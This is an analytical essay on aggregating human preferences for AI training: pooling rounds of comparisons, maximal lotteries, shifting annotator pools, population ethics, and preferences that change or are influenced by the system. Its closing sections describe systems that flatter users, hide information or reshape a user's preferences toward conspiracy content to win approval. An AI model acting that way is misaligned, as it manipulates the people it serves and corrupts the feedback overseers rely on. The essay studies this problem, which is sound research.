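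A developer could average the scores from the two rounds instead. If A scores higher than B in each round, A's average must be higher too. Anchoring to the previous model has the same effect in the ideal case, since it adds up the scores. Both methods avoid the paradox, but their results are noisier because they give a score based on 10 comparisons as much influence as one based on 100.

Pooling also works if every pair of answers gets the same number of comparisons within a round. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by their total wins, as the Borda count does. An answer with more wins than another in both rounds has more wins overall, even if one round has more comparisons than the other.

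Even with balanced comparisons, near-copies can change the ranking. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the Borda count is very sensitive to them. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, and a new model adds a slightly worse version of B. If each person compares every pair, A wins 60 comparisons against each version of B, for a total of 120. B wins 40 against A and all 100 against its near-copy, for a total of 140, so it moves into first place. Successive models often write similar answers, so this could easily happen between rounds.

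### Maximal lotteries

Another way to combine preferences is to choose an option at random, with some options more likely than others. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, explain the idea as a game. Two players each assign a probability to every option, then draw one at random. Each player wants to draw an option that people prefer to the opponent's. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, the lottery always picks that option.

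If option A beats every other option in both rounds, a maximal lottery still picks A when the rounds are pooled, however uneven the counts. Maximal lotteries use only direct comparisons, and A's pooled share against each option lies between its shares in the two rounds, so Simpson's paradox cannot reverse A's wins. In the example with C, nobody compared A with B, so neither round contains direct evidence for putting A first.

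Uneven counts can still change the result if the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60 per cent of the votes in round 1 and 80 per cent in round 2. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third in both rounds.

| Pair | Comparisons in round 1 | Comparisons in round 2 | Pooled share of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 100 | 300 | 75% |
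| B beats C | 300 | 100 | 65% |
| C beats A | 200 | 200 | 70% |

The pooled lottery picks A 25 per cent of the time, B 33 per cent and C 42 per cent. If every pair had the same mix of old and new comparisons, the probabilities would stay at one third, because a lottery that no opponent can beat in either round is also unbeatable in a weighted average of the two.

Maximal lotteries also change abruptly when a majority changes. In the original example, with only A and B, the lottery would always pick A after round 1 and always pick B after round 2 if the developer used only the new data. Ma and colleagues add a regularization term, which can penalize very uneven probabilities. This makes the solution unique and ensures that small changes in people's preferences change the lottery only slightly. With a quadratic penalty of the right strength, the model would pick A 70 per cent of the time after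 round 1 and 40 per cent after round 2. Reinforcement still holds under the same condition about the mix of comparisons, provided both rounds use the same penalty.

### Conditions that can fail within one dataset

Not every failure comes from pooling. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting these models with Bradley-Terry can violate the Pareto principle, ranking B above A even though every annotator prefers A. It can also contradict a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Both failures occur even when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

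Because all the answers share one set of weights, comparisons between other answers can shift the weights enough to reverse a unanimous verdict on A and B. The Pareto principle therefore fails the rough version of the recurrence test for these models. A ranking can match everyone's preference for A in one round and contradict it in the next, even if nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Ge and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the Bradley-Terry model does satisfy the Pareto principle if it can give each answer any score.

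Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They show that if each pair has only one annotator's label, as is common in practice, the reward model gives the highest score to any answer that beats all the others. But the "majority" for each pair is then a single person, so the guarantee is weak evidence of what most people would prefer.

If several annotators label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their votes with a single label for the majority's choice. This ensures that the reward model follows the majority whenever the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking. However, it would reduce the 210 to 190 split in our pooled comparisons of A and B to a simple win for B. Ge and colleagues also prove that if scores are weighted sums of features, any rule using only majority results must sometimes violate the Pareto principle, so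 majority labels wouldn't satisfy both conditions in their setting.

### When outputs become training data

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study what happens if selection and retraining continue indefinitely. Two parties select a model's outputs. The Owner, who represents the developer, decides which ones the next model learns from. The Public then decides which of the new model's outputs to keep, for instance by sharing or upvoting them, and these join the dataset. Each party selects from a random pool of outputs, keeping output $x_i$ with probability

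$$\frac{e^{r(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r$ is that party's score for an output.

The long-run result depends on which outputs each party scores highest. Suppose a model's answers start out as 30 per cent brief, 40 per cent detailed, 10 per cent funny and 20 per cent formal.

| Overlap | Owner's favourites | Public's favourites | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Brief and funny | Brief and funny | 75% brief, 25% funny |
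| Partial | Brief and detailed | Brief and funny | Brief |
| None | Brief and detailed | Funny, but detailed over brief | Detailed |

If the parties agree completely, only their favourites survive, in their original proportions. If they agree partly, only the favourites they have in common survive. If they have none in common, the survivors all come from the Owner's favourites, and the Public can only influence which ones survive.

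The categories depend on exact ties. If the Owner scored brief answers at 1 and detailed ones at 0.99, detailed answers would no longer be among its favourites, and the last row would end with brief answers instead. But with large pools, the Owner's selection would halve the odds of detailed answers against brief ones only about every 70 rounds, so what a developer sees after 15 versions could be very different from the long-run result.

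Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for parties with different favourites. No process of this kind can have all three of the following properties:

- Outputs that are favourites of only one party keep a positive share in the long run.
- Swapping the two parties' preferences doesn't change the result.
- The result doesn't depend on the initial mix of outputs.

Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must choose which property to give up, but their other theorems suggest that designers can't choose freely. Whenever the parties' favourites differ, outputs that only the Public likes best disappear, even if the designer gives up the other two properties. A developer who wants to preserve those outputs would need a different selection process.

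The Owner's power also depends on how the equations link one round to the next. Suppose the Owner thinks A is three times as good as B, the Public thinks the reverse, and the pools are large. Starting from even odds, the Owner's selection makes the odds 3 to 1 in favor of A, and the Public's brings them back to even. If each round started from what the Public had kept, neither party would win. But in Falahati and colleagues' equations, the new model copies the Owner's selection, while the Public's choices only go into the dataset. The Owner's advantage may therefore come less from going first than from having the model copy its selection.

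Two small experiments illustrate the theory. In a simulation with points on a plane, the outputs moved towards the Owner's region when the parties shared no favourites. However, the Owner kept 100 points from a dataset that began with 1,000, while the Public kept 50 out of 200. The Owner's selection was therefore stricter as well as earlier, and the simulation can't separate the effect of strictness from that of timing.

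The other experiment trained GPT-2, an early language model, with parties who preferred sentences of different lengths. When their preferences didn't overlap, sentence length settled at around four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as 1 to 3 words in one place and 3 to 4 in another, so it's unclear whether the result fell within that range.

The theory assumes that both parties' preferences stay fixed, that each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly, and that the original data eventually become a negligible share of the dataset. In model collapse, training on a model's own outputs makes them less and less varied. Lambert says developers can largely avoid this by mixing in human data and filtering for quality. Here, though, the selection itself removes the variety, so stricter filtering would speed up the loss. Fresh human data could slow it, but only if the developer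 keeps adding enough to make up a lasting share of each new model's training data.

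## When the voters are not the same people from round to round

Fresh human data usually comes from new annotators. Whether that matters depends on what the developer, or any other group, carries over from earlier rounds.

Hayashi's histories and his dynamic consistency condition both assume a fixed set of individuals. If someone joins later, the history has no record of his past, and the earlier ranking doesn't cover his future. Dietrich and List's condition for yes-or-no judgments also assumes that the members stay the same. Counting ballots is less demanding because it doesn't require knowing who cast them.

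### Fresh samples of the same population

Changing the voters does little harm if every round draws a fair sample from a stable population. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats preference data as a random sample of pairs, each a question and one person's answer to it. The group uses the sample to choose a policy (a set of answers to all the questions) from a limited set, such as the policies a language model can carry out. Qiu measures a policy by the share of people who agree with it on a randomly drawn question. This share depends only on how answers to each question are distributed across the population, so it doesn't matter whether anyone answers twice or returns for the next round.

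For yes-or-no questions, Qiu proves that a large enough sample measures every available policy to within an error of $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is enough to collect

$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, d \left(\log d + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

pairs, where $c$ is a constant and $d$ measures how flexible the available policies are. Specifically, $d$ is the largest number of questions on which they can produce every possible combination of answers. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as much data. The policy that agrees best with the sample is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one available, because it may look $\varepsilon$ better than it is while the best one looks $\varepsilon$ worse. Qiu leaves $c$ unspecified, so the formula shows how the required sample grows but not how many annotators a developer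 should hire.

Individual verdicts can still flip between rounds. If 51 per cent of the population prefers A to B, two rounds of 100 random annotators will produce opposite majorities about 41 per cent of the time. With 10,000 annotators in each round, this falls to about 4 per cent. By Qiu's measure such a reversal matters little, because 49 per cent of people agree with the wrong answer, almost as many as agree with the right one.

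Good sampling also does not solve the older problems of voting. Qiu proves that an impossibility theorem like Arrow's holds for rules that work from samples when questions have three or more possible answers.

### When the mix of annotators changes

Annotators are rarely a random sample, and the mix can change from one round to the next. Suppose 70 per cent of group X and 30 per cent of group Y prefer A to B. Group X makes up 80 per cent of the annotators in round 1 and 40 per cent in round 2.

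| | Share from X | Share from Y | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Round 2 | 40% | 60% | 46% |
| Round 2, reweighted | 80% | 20% | 62% |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A Bradley-Terry model would put A ahead by 0.49 after round 1 and behind by 0.16 after round 2. Reinforcement doesn't help because X and Y disagree, and it applies only when separate electorates reach the same result.

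The developer can correct the result by counting each annotator from X twice and each annotator from Y one third of a time. Pollsters routinely make similar corrections. Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, so 100 annotators weighted this way are about as informative as 60 in the right proportions. If only two of the 100 came from X, each would have to count 40 times, and if none did, the developer could not correct the result this way.

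Someone also has to decide which mix is right. If 80 per cent of the system's users still belong to X, the correct figure is 62 per cent. But if many X users have left and the users now resemble the round 2 annotators, the correct figure is 46 per cent, and reweighting to the old mix would give people who have left a say over those who remain.

Reweighting assumes that the people from X in round 2 think like those in round 1. If support for A within X had fallen to 50 per cent, the reweighted total would be 46 per cent. The developer couldn't tell from the totals whether members of X had changed their minds or different members had taken part.

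### What a newcomer's past is worth

Knowing the size of each group is no longer enough when weights depend on what each person has received. Hayashi's exponential rule lowers a person's weight as their past utility rises, so it needs a figure for everyone. Suppose two incumbents have past utilities of 1 and 2, a newcomer has 0, all three start with equal weights, and $\lambda$ is 1. The newcomer's weight is

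$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-1} + e^{-2}} = 0.665$$

The table shows what happens if we add 5 to both incumbents' pasts, or subtract 5.

| Incumbents' past utilities | First incumbent's weight | Second incumbent's weight | Newcomer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| −4 and −3 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 |

If the incumbents were alone, their weights would be 0.731 and 0.269 in every row, because adding the same amount to both their past utilities doesn't change the weights. In a fixed group, we can therefore measure utility from any zero point. But once a newcomer joins with a past utility of 0, the choice of zero point can give him almost all the weight or almost none.

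The problem remains after a newcomer has been in the group for some time. If we move the zero point so that every year's utility rises by 1, the total for a member of ten years rises by 10 and the total for a member of two years rises by 2. Discounting shrinks the later additions, but the two totals still rise by different amounts.

We could credit the newcomer with the incumbents' average past of 1.5. His weight would then be 0.307, and moving the zero point would no longer affect it. But a child born into a village that had prospered for thirty years would have the same claims as someone who had enjoyed those years.

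A past of 0 is also strange for an adult who has lived elsewhere. If a retired millionaire moves to the village, recording his past as 0 would imply that he has never had anything. The village has to decide whether a person's history covers their whole life or only what the village provided. A developer that wanted to compensate people whom earlier models had served badly would face the same choice with new users.

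Missing records can make compensation impossible. Suppose one of two people has a past utility of 0 and the other has 4. With $\lambda$ at 1, their weights should be 0.982 and 0.018. If nobody knows which person has the 4, the group has no basis for treating them differently and must weight them equally. A developer whose annotators are anonymous has the same problem.

A group that adds up utilities can ignore these histories, but it still needs a meaningful zero point for utility if its decisions affect how many people will exist.

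### Critical levels and the dead

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people exist. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, follow the field's usual convention that a lifetime utility of zero is neutral. A life above zero is worth living for the person who lives it, while a person whose lifetime utility is below zero would, if rational, self-interested and fully informed, prefer to have had none of their experiences.

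This gives the newcomer calculation a definite meaning. A newborn's past is 0 because he hasn't experienced anything, and adding 5 to the incumbents' pasts means they really have had better lives. The weight of 0.997 reflects a judgment that a newborn comes first when his elders have lived well. It is less extreme than it looks because it applies to the first small gains he receives. If he can already expect 6 units from his future and $\lambda$ is still 1, a further small gain for him counts as much as the same gain for an incumbent who has had 6 and expects nothing more.

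The convention doesn't settle whether adding a person makes an outcome better. Blackorby and colleagues favour rules that score an outcome by

$$\sum_i \left[g(u_i) - g(\alpha)\right]$$

where $u_i$ is a person's lifetime utility and $g$ is an increasing function that can give less weight to gains for people who are already well off. With $g(u) = 1 - e^{-\lambda u}$, it ranks lives in a fixed population as Hayashi's exponential rule does with equal weights. The critical level, $\alpha$, is the lifetime utility at which adding a person without affecting anyone else leaves the outcome equally good. It cancels whenever the same number of people exist under both options.

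Suppose a village has two people, each with a lifetime utility of 10, and could add a third with a lifetime utility of 3. In the simplest case, where $g(u) = u$, the rules give different results.

| Rule | Score without the third person | Score with the third person |
|---|---|---|
| Add up utilities ($\alpha = 0$) | 20 | 23 |
| Critical level of 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Average utility | 10 | 7.67 |

Blackorby and colleagues recommend a critical level above zero to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If $\alpha$ is 0, a world of 1,001 people with lifetime utilities of 1 is better than a world of ten people with 100 each, and a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives can be better than any number of excellent ones. But a positive critical level has drawbacks that seem serious. Adding someone whose life is worth living can make the outcome worse. With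 $\alpha$ at 5, adding one person with a utility of −10 is even better than adding four people with 1 each, because the first option lowers the score by 15 and the second by 16.

If people unaffected by a choice never influence it, the critical level must be the same for every population. Suppose $c$ is the critical level for one population, so that adding someone with utility $c$ leaves the outcome equally good. The outcomes with and without that person remain equally good if we add a second, unaffected population to both. They also remain equally good if we then remove the first population from both, since its members are unaffected too. Adding someone with utility $c$ to the second population therefore also leaves the outcome equally good.

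Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, start from independence of the utilities of the dead, a condition that looks much weaker than independence from everyone who is unaffected. Under this condition, the ranking of two options must not depend on how well people fared if their lives are already over and they had the same birth dates, lifespans and lifetime utilities under both options.

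This weak condition implies the strong one when combined with a Pareto principle for lifetimes. The Pareto principle makes two outcomes equally good if everyone has the same lifetime utility in both, even if people live at different times in the two. We can therefore imagine that everyone whom a choice doesn't affect lived and died before anyone else was born. They then count as dead, so their utilities can't matter to the choice.

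Average utility fails the condition. Suppose the village has two living members with utility 10 each and eight dead ones, and is deciding whether to add a child with utility 6. If the dead had 2 each, adding the child raises the average from 3.6 to 3.8. If they had 12 each, it lowers the average from 11.6 to 11.1. Miyagishima's maximin rule would also have a problem if people could die, because once the person with the worst life was dead, nobody could raise the minimum, and society would be indifferent between all options that kept everyone else above it. His leximin version avoids this by comparing the next-worst life.

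Hayashi's exponential rule satisfies the condition. A dead person adds the same amount to every option's score, so removing them doesn't change the living members' relative weights. This makes deaths much easier to handle than arrivals.

The working-paper version of *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995) concludes, however, that the pasts of living people must matter to some extent if a rule is to be ethically acceptable. Blackorby and colleagues also report a 1996 result in which they required society to evaluate future utilities separately from past ones. With some other axioms, this requirement forces the critical level to zero and brings back the repugnant conclusion.

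The working paper also rules out social discounting, which gives less weight to people who live later. Extending Hayashi's formula to newcomers by discounting their utility back to the group's year 0 would conflict with this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extended formula would count the whole life of someone born in year 20 at 12 per cent of its value.

These principles don't justify ignoring people who stop using an AI system. Former users are usually still alive, and the system may be the reason they left. Suppose three users' satisfaction scores are 8, 6 and 1. If the third stops using the system, the average rises from 5 to 7 even though nobody is better served.

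### Can the first generation bind the rest?

Rules like these compare utilities between people. If voters supply only rankings, Arrow's theorem rules out any reasonable method for a finite group, but an endless sequence of generations seems to escape the theorem. *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2010) recounts how John Ferejohn and Talbot Page removed most of this exception in 1978. They treated each generation as one voter who ranks whole streams of outcomes. They kept Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship and added stationarity, the condition that if two streams share a first outcome, deleting it never changes how society ranks them. Any rule that satisfies these conditions must make the first generation a dictator.

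They left open whether such a rule exists. Edward Packel proved in 1980 that none does, and Bossert and Suzumura show that this holds even if society may leave some options unranked. Their proof uses streams like these, which continue in the same pattern forever.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream | B | B | A | B | A |
| Second stream | B | A | B | A | B |
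| Third stream | A | B | A | B | A |

Odd-numbered generations want A in their own period and even-numbered ones want B. The first generation also wants A in period 3 if its own period is the same either way. Every generation therefore prefers the first stream (B, B, A, B, A, …) to the second (B, A, B, A, …), and the Pareto principle requires society to agree. Deleting the opening B from both turns the first stream into the second and the second into the third (A, B, A, B, …), so stationarity requires society to prefer the second to the third. But the third stream gives every generation what it wants, so the Pareto principle requires the opposite preference.

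The problem with Ferejohn and Page's condition is that it deletes the first outcome but keeps the first generation's ballot, so every remaining outcome moves one period earlier and is judged by the previous generation's preferences. Bossert and Suzumura propose deleting the ballot along with the outcome. They also assume that each generation cares only about its own period. Under that assumption, only one rule satisfies their condition, the Pareto conditions and Arrow's independence condition. They call it chronological dictatorship. The first generation decides, the second chooses among whatever the first finds equally good, and so on.

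This gives later generations some say, but a trivial benefit to the first generation still outweighs any loss to all the others. The result depends on having only rankings, so it doesn't show that a developer's first annotators must dictate to later ones, but it does give a reason to be careful with old ballots. If generations care only about their own periods, one rule that satisfies the original stationarity test and the weak Pareto principle judges every period by the first generation's tastes. A reward model trained only on round 1 does something similar when it scores answers for people who joined in round 10.

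### Replacing the jury

Rachel Freedman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines that researchers had built AI in 1956, aligned it to their own values, and used it as widely as people now use language models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system to prevent this kind of value lock-in without repeating all of training. The system keeps the parts of a reward model that are expensive to train and replaces the voters.

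The developer first uses a large set of comparisons to learn a few reward components that each score answers on one dimension. Each annotator's personal reward model is a sum of these components, weighted for that annotator. A jury of these models ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values may have changed, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions and fits new weights without changing the components. Earlier research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough to fit one person's weights.

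Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The components were six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She set the weights by hand. For instance, three quarters of the 16th-century group were traditionalists who put high weight on authority and purity, and 70 per cent of the 21st-century group were progressives who put negative weight on both. The fitted models ranked 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of answers in the same order as the simulated people's true values.

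She then drew 200 juries of 30 for each period, and 200 mixed juries with equal numbers from all three periods. The juries chose among numbered answers to three questions, using four voting rules. The table gives the answer that won most often, or both answers where the rules disagreed.

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
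| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 |

All four rules agreed in seven of the nine cases with jurors from a single century, but in only one of the three with a mixed jury. Freedman concludes that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from different periods. Keeping old voters also had a drawback in the mixed juries. Two thirds of the jurors came from the past, so the most frequent winner never matched the 21st-century jury's under any rule.

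A sliding-window jury limits this by dropping jurors after a fixed number of rounds, $\omega$. Freedman bounds the distance between the jury's values and the current population's:

$$\text{distance} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the most the population's values can move in one round. If $\delta$ is 0.02 and the jury covers five rounds, out-of-date jurors add at most 0.04. Using only the latest round removes this term but leaves a fifth as many jurors, which increases the sampling error. Extra jurors reduce that error slowly. With six components, halving it at the rate Freedman expects would take more than 32 times as many jurors. Even a small distance can change the outcome when a vote is close.

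The experiment shows that the parts of the system work together, but it provides little evidence about how values actually change. Judgments differ between centuries because Freedman gave the centuries different weights, and she acknowledges that researchers have validated the six concerns across present-day populations but not across time. The conference abstract of *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* mentions PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many users, but the paper's experiments use only simulated annotators.

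The fixed components are a more serious limitation. If later generations care about something that none of the components captures, no choice of weights can represent it, and asking them the original questions may not reveal it. This failure couldn't show up in the experiment, because Freedman built everyone's true values from the same six concerns. Her bound doesn't cover it either, since it applies only to values that the components can express.

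The system avoids the newcomer's problem with the zero point. Jurors submit rankings, so adding 5 to all of a juror's scores changes nothing, and a newcomer on the jury has one vote like everyone else. For the same reason, the system can't compensate anyone whom earlier models served badly. By design, Freedman's bound doesn't distinguish between new people arriving and existing people changing their minds, because both shift the distribution of values.

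## When the same voters change their minds

A developer that can identify its annotators can tell new voters from returning ones who have changed their minds, but it still has to work out why someone answered differently the second time. Hayashi's theory doesn't help with this because it assumes settled views.

### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose Anna preferred answer A to answer B in March and prefers B in September.

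| Cause | What may have happened | What her March ballot is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She misread an answer, or found the two almost equally good | As much as her September ballot |
| New information | She has learned that the medicine A recommends is unsafe | Little on this question, though it may still show what she cares about |
| A change of values | She now cares more about frankness than politeness | It accurately records a view she no longer holds |
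| Influence | Months of using the system have given her a taste for its style | Possibly more than her September ballot, because it predates the influence |

A developer that uses only the newest ballots does well when voters changed their minds because of new information. If the cause is noise, it throws away good data, and if the cause is influence, it keeps the more doubtful ballots and discards the better ones. If Anna's values changed, both of her ballots are accurate, so whether the March ballot should count can't be settled statistically and depends on how much say her earlier self should have.

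The causes can also overlap. If Anna learned about the medicine from the system itself, she has received new information and the system has influenced her.

### Why noise comes first

Suppose Anna's view never changes, but she picks the wrong answer by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Her answers in two sessions differ whenever she makes a mistake in exactly one of them, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. If every annotator were like her, nearly a fifth of repeated comparisons would get a different answer the second time, even though nobody had changed their mind.

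If the developer discarded the older answers, the error rate would stay at 10 per cent. Keeping three answers from Anna and using the majority would reduce it to 2.8 per cent.

To separate noise from change, a developer can ask the same question twice within a session as well as across sessions. People's values rarely change within half an hour, so disagreement within a session mostly measures noise. If $w$ is the rate of disagreement within a session and $b$ the rate between sessions, the share of people whose settled view has reversed is

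$$c = \frac{b - w}{1 - 2w}$$

If disagreement is 18 per cent within sessions and 24.4 per cent between them, 10 per cent of people have really changed their minds. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, $w$ will be too low and the developer will mistake some noise for change.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart, each with 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognize. The results cover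 the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

Participants departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Two answers from the same participant to the same comparison would disagree more often than this, between 11 and 32 per cent of the time if departures were independent. Anna, who has a settled view and a 10 per cent error rate, would fit within this range, so these figures don't show that anyone changed their mind.

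Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability was more than random noise, because it was greater among participants who found a comparison difficult or took more features into account. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because close comparisons produce more reversals even when nobody's values change. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone with fixed values picks her preferred patient 88 per cent of the time if the scores differ by 2, but only 62 per cent if they differ by 0.5.

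A second test gives better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session, and found that a participant's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Steady noise wouldn't have this effect, because mistakes made two days apart are no more alike than mistakes made eight days apart. But the correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, so time explains very little of the disagreement.

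The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures. The two largest groups were the 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both stable, and the 153 for whom both were unstable. The unstable group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. But the measure of these changes adds up their squares from one session to the next, so it can only rise over time, and estimation error in models fitted to 60 answers would also raise it.

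Unstable participants were harder to predict. Models trained on one participant's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but this model did worse than the individual ones for every group. Among unstable participants, the individual models also made more errors the further a session was from the one used for training, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. It could mean that old ballots go out of date within days, or that people answered more carelessly in later sessions.

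The stable group also came to rely on fewer features over time. The developer should prefer their earlier answers if they were tired, but their later ones if they had gradually worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Their participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over a week or two, so the study provides little evidence about changes over years or about judgments of a chatbot's answers.

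Researchers who reuse such data often leave out this instability. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) tests rules for collective consent on data from the kidney survey, with a single set of weights for each of 301 voters. This is enough to compare the rules, but not to show whether the group would have reached the same verdict two days later.

### Preferences as states

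A group's decisions can also change its members' preferences. Parkes and Procaccia, in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, give the example of MoveOn, an online advocacy group whose members may change their minds about which cause to take up next once the group has campaigned for the current one.

Parkes and Procaccia model this as a Markov decision process, a standard description of repeated decisions. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy specifies which action to take in every state. Here, a state is a preference profile, meaning a list of everybody's current rankings, and an action is the choice of one option. A policy therefore picks a winning option for every possible profile, which is what social choice theorists call a social choice function.

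Suppose Anna always prefers A, Ben always prefers B, and Cara can be persuaded. Only two preference profiles can then occur, and Cara decides the majority in both. The designer gets a reward of 1 whenever the group chooses A while a majority prefers it.

| Current profile | If the group chooses A | If the group chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Cara prefers A | Reward 1, and she still prefers A | Reward 0, and she still prefers A |
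| Cara prefers B | Reward 0, and she switches to A with probability ½ | Reward 0, and she still prefers B |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a majority for A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to the designer. If Cara starts out preferring B, the best policy is to choose A against the majority's wishes until she comes round. The value $V$ of doing so satisfies

$$V = 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} V\right)$$

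which gives about 8.2. Following the majority would mean choosing B for ever, with a value of 0.

Parkes and Procaccia don't want designers to override voters like this, so they look for the best policy that also satisfies the usual axioms of voting. Some axioms carry over more easily than others.

| Axiom | What it requires | How it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Never choose an option if everyone prefers another one | Applies to each profile separately |
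| Unanimity | Choose any option that everyone ranks first | Applies to each profile separately |
| Condorcet consistency | Choose any option that a majority prefers to each of the others | Applies to each profile separately |
| Ontoness | Every option wins in at least one profile | Links different profiles, but an efficient method exists |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's favourite wins in every profile | Links different profiles, but an efficient method exists |
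| Monotonicity | Extra support never makes a winning option lose | Links different profiles, and the paper offers no efficient method |

In the example, Condorcet consistency protects Cara because it requires the group to choose B while she prefers it. Pareto optimality doesn't protect her, because Anna and Ben never agree. Non-dictatorship doesn't either, because the group could choose Anna's favourite in both profiles that can occur and still satisfy the axiom by overruling Anna in a profile that never arises.

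The efficient methods depend on symmetry among voters. Ten voters ranking three options have 6¹⁰ possible profiles, or about 60 million. But if all ten respond to decisions in the same way and the reward doesn't depend on who holds which ranking, the methods only have to count how many voters hold each ranking, which leaves 3,003 cases.

*Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (Kulkarni and Neth, 2020) uses the same framework to characterize rewards that agree with utilitarian rules. It also discusses cases where imposing social choice axioms may not lead to the best long-run outcome. The designer who wants a majority for A would fault Condorcet consistency for this, but Cara might reasonably call it a merit.

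Such a policy is forward-looking. It depends only on the current profile, so the group must treat Cara the same whether she has always preferred A or came to prefer it because the group kept choosing it. Parkes and Procaccia point out that a state could include the history, but policies would then no longer be ordinary social choice functions, and the axioms would need adapting.

### When the system changes the voters

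The same problem arises in training if round 1's model shifts opinion towards its own outputs. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that A, the answer round 1 favoured, is better than B. Without the model's influence, round 2's annotators would have an 80 per cent chance of approving of A if it is better and a 20 per cent chance if it is worse. Their approval would raise the developer's confidence in A from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose the model has influenced the annotators, so that these chances are 90 and 80 per cent. Their approval would raise the developer's confidence only to 53 per cent. Collecting more ballots from the same annotators wouldn't help much, because the model has influenced all of them.

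*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's influence as a departure from the way people's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. A developer could estimate this by withholding the system from a random group. Suppose support for A was 40 per cent before round 1, and afterwards is 60 per cent among users and 45 per cent among the group without access. Opinion would have moved by 5 points anyway, so the system accounts for the other 15.

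This comparison doesn't show whether the influence was bad. Users may prefer A because the model flattered them, or because it explained something they hadn't understood. The comparison would also understate the influence if users passed their new opinions on to people without access.

### Which self should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system whose users' preferences change. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He scores the content at −100 before he changes and at 100 afterwards. The table shows the total score for three rounds of such content. We can suppose that doing nothing scores 0.

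| Whose judgment counts | Total | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | It can lock in views that he would have outgrown |
| Bob at the time of each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | It favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Bob at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | It ignores every objection he had before the system changed him |

Carroll and colleagues compare the middle row to recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time. They compare the last row to standard RLHF, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. RLHF can therefore favour answers that win annotators over by flattery or by hiding information.

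Only Bob's initial preferences protect him here, which supports keeping ballots from before people used the system. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer asked him, relying on those preferences would favour showing him more conspiracy content, even if he later lost interest. Retraining on new preferences might not help him either, because if the system keeps him a believer, he will ask for the same content in the next round.

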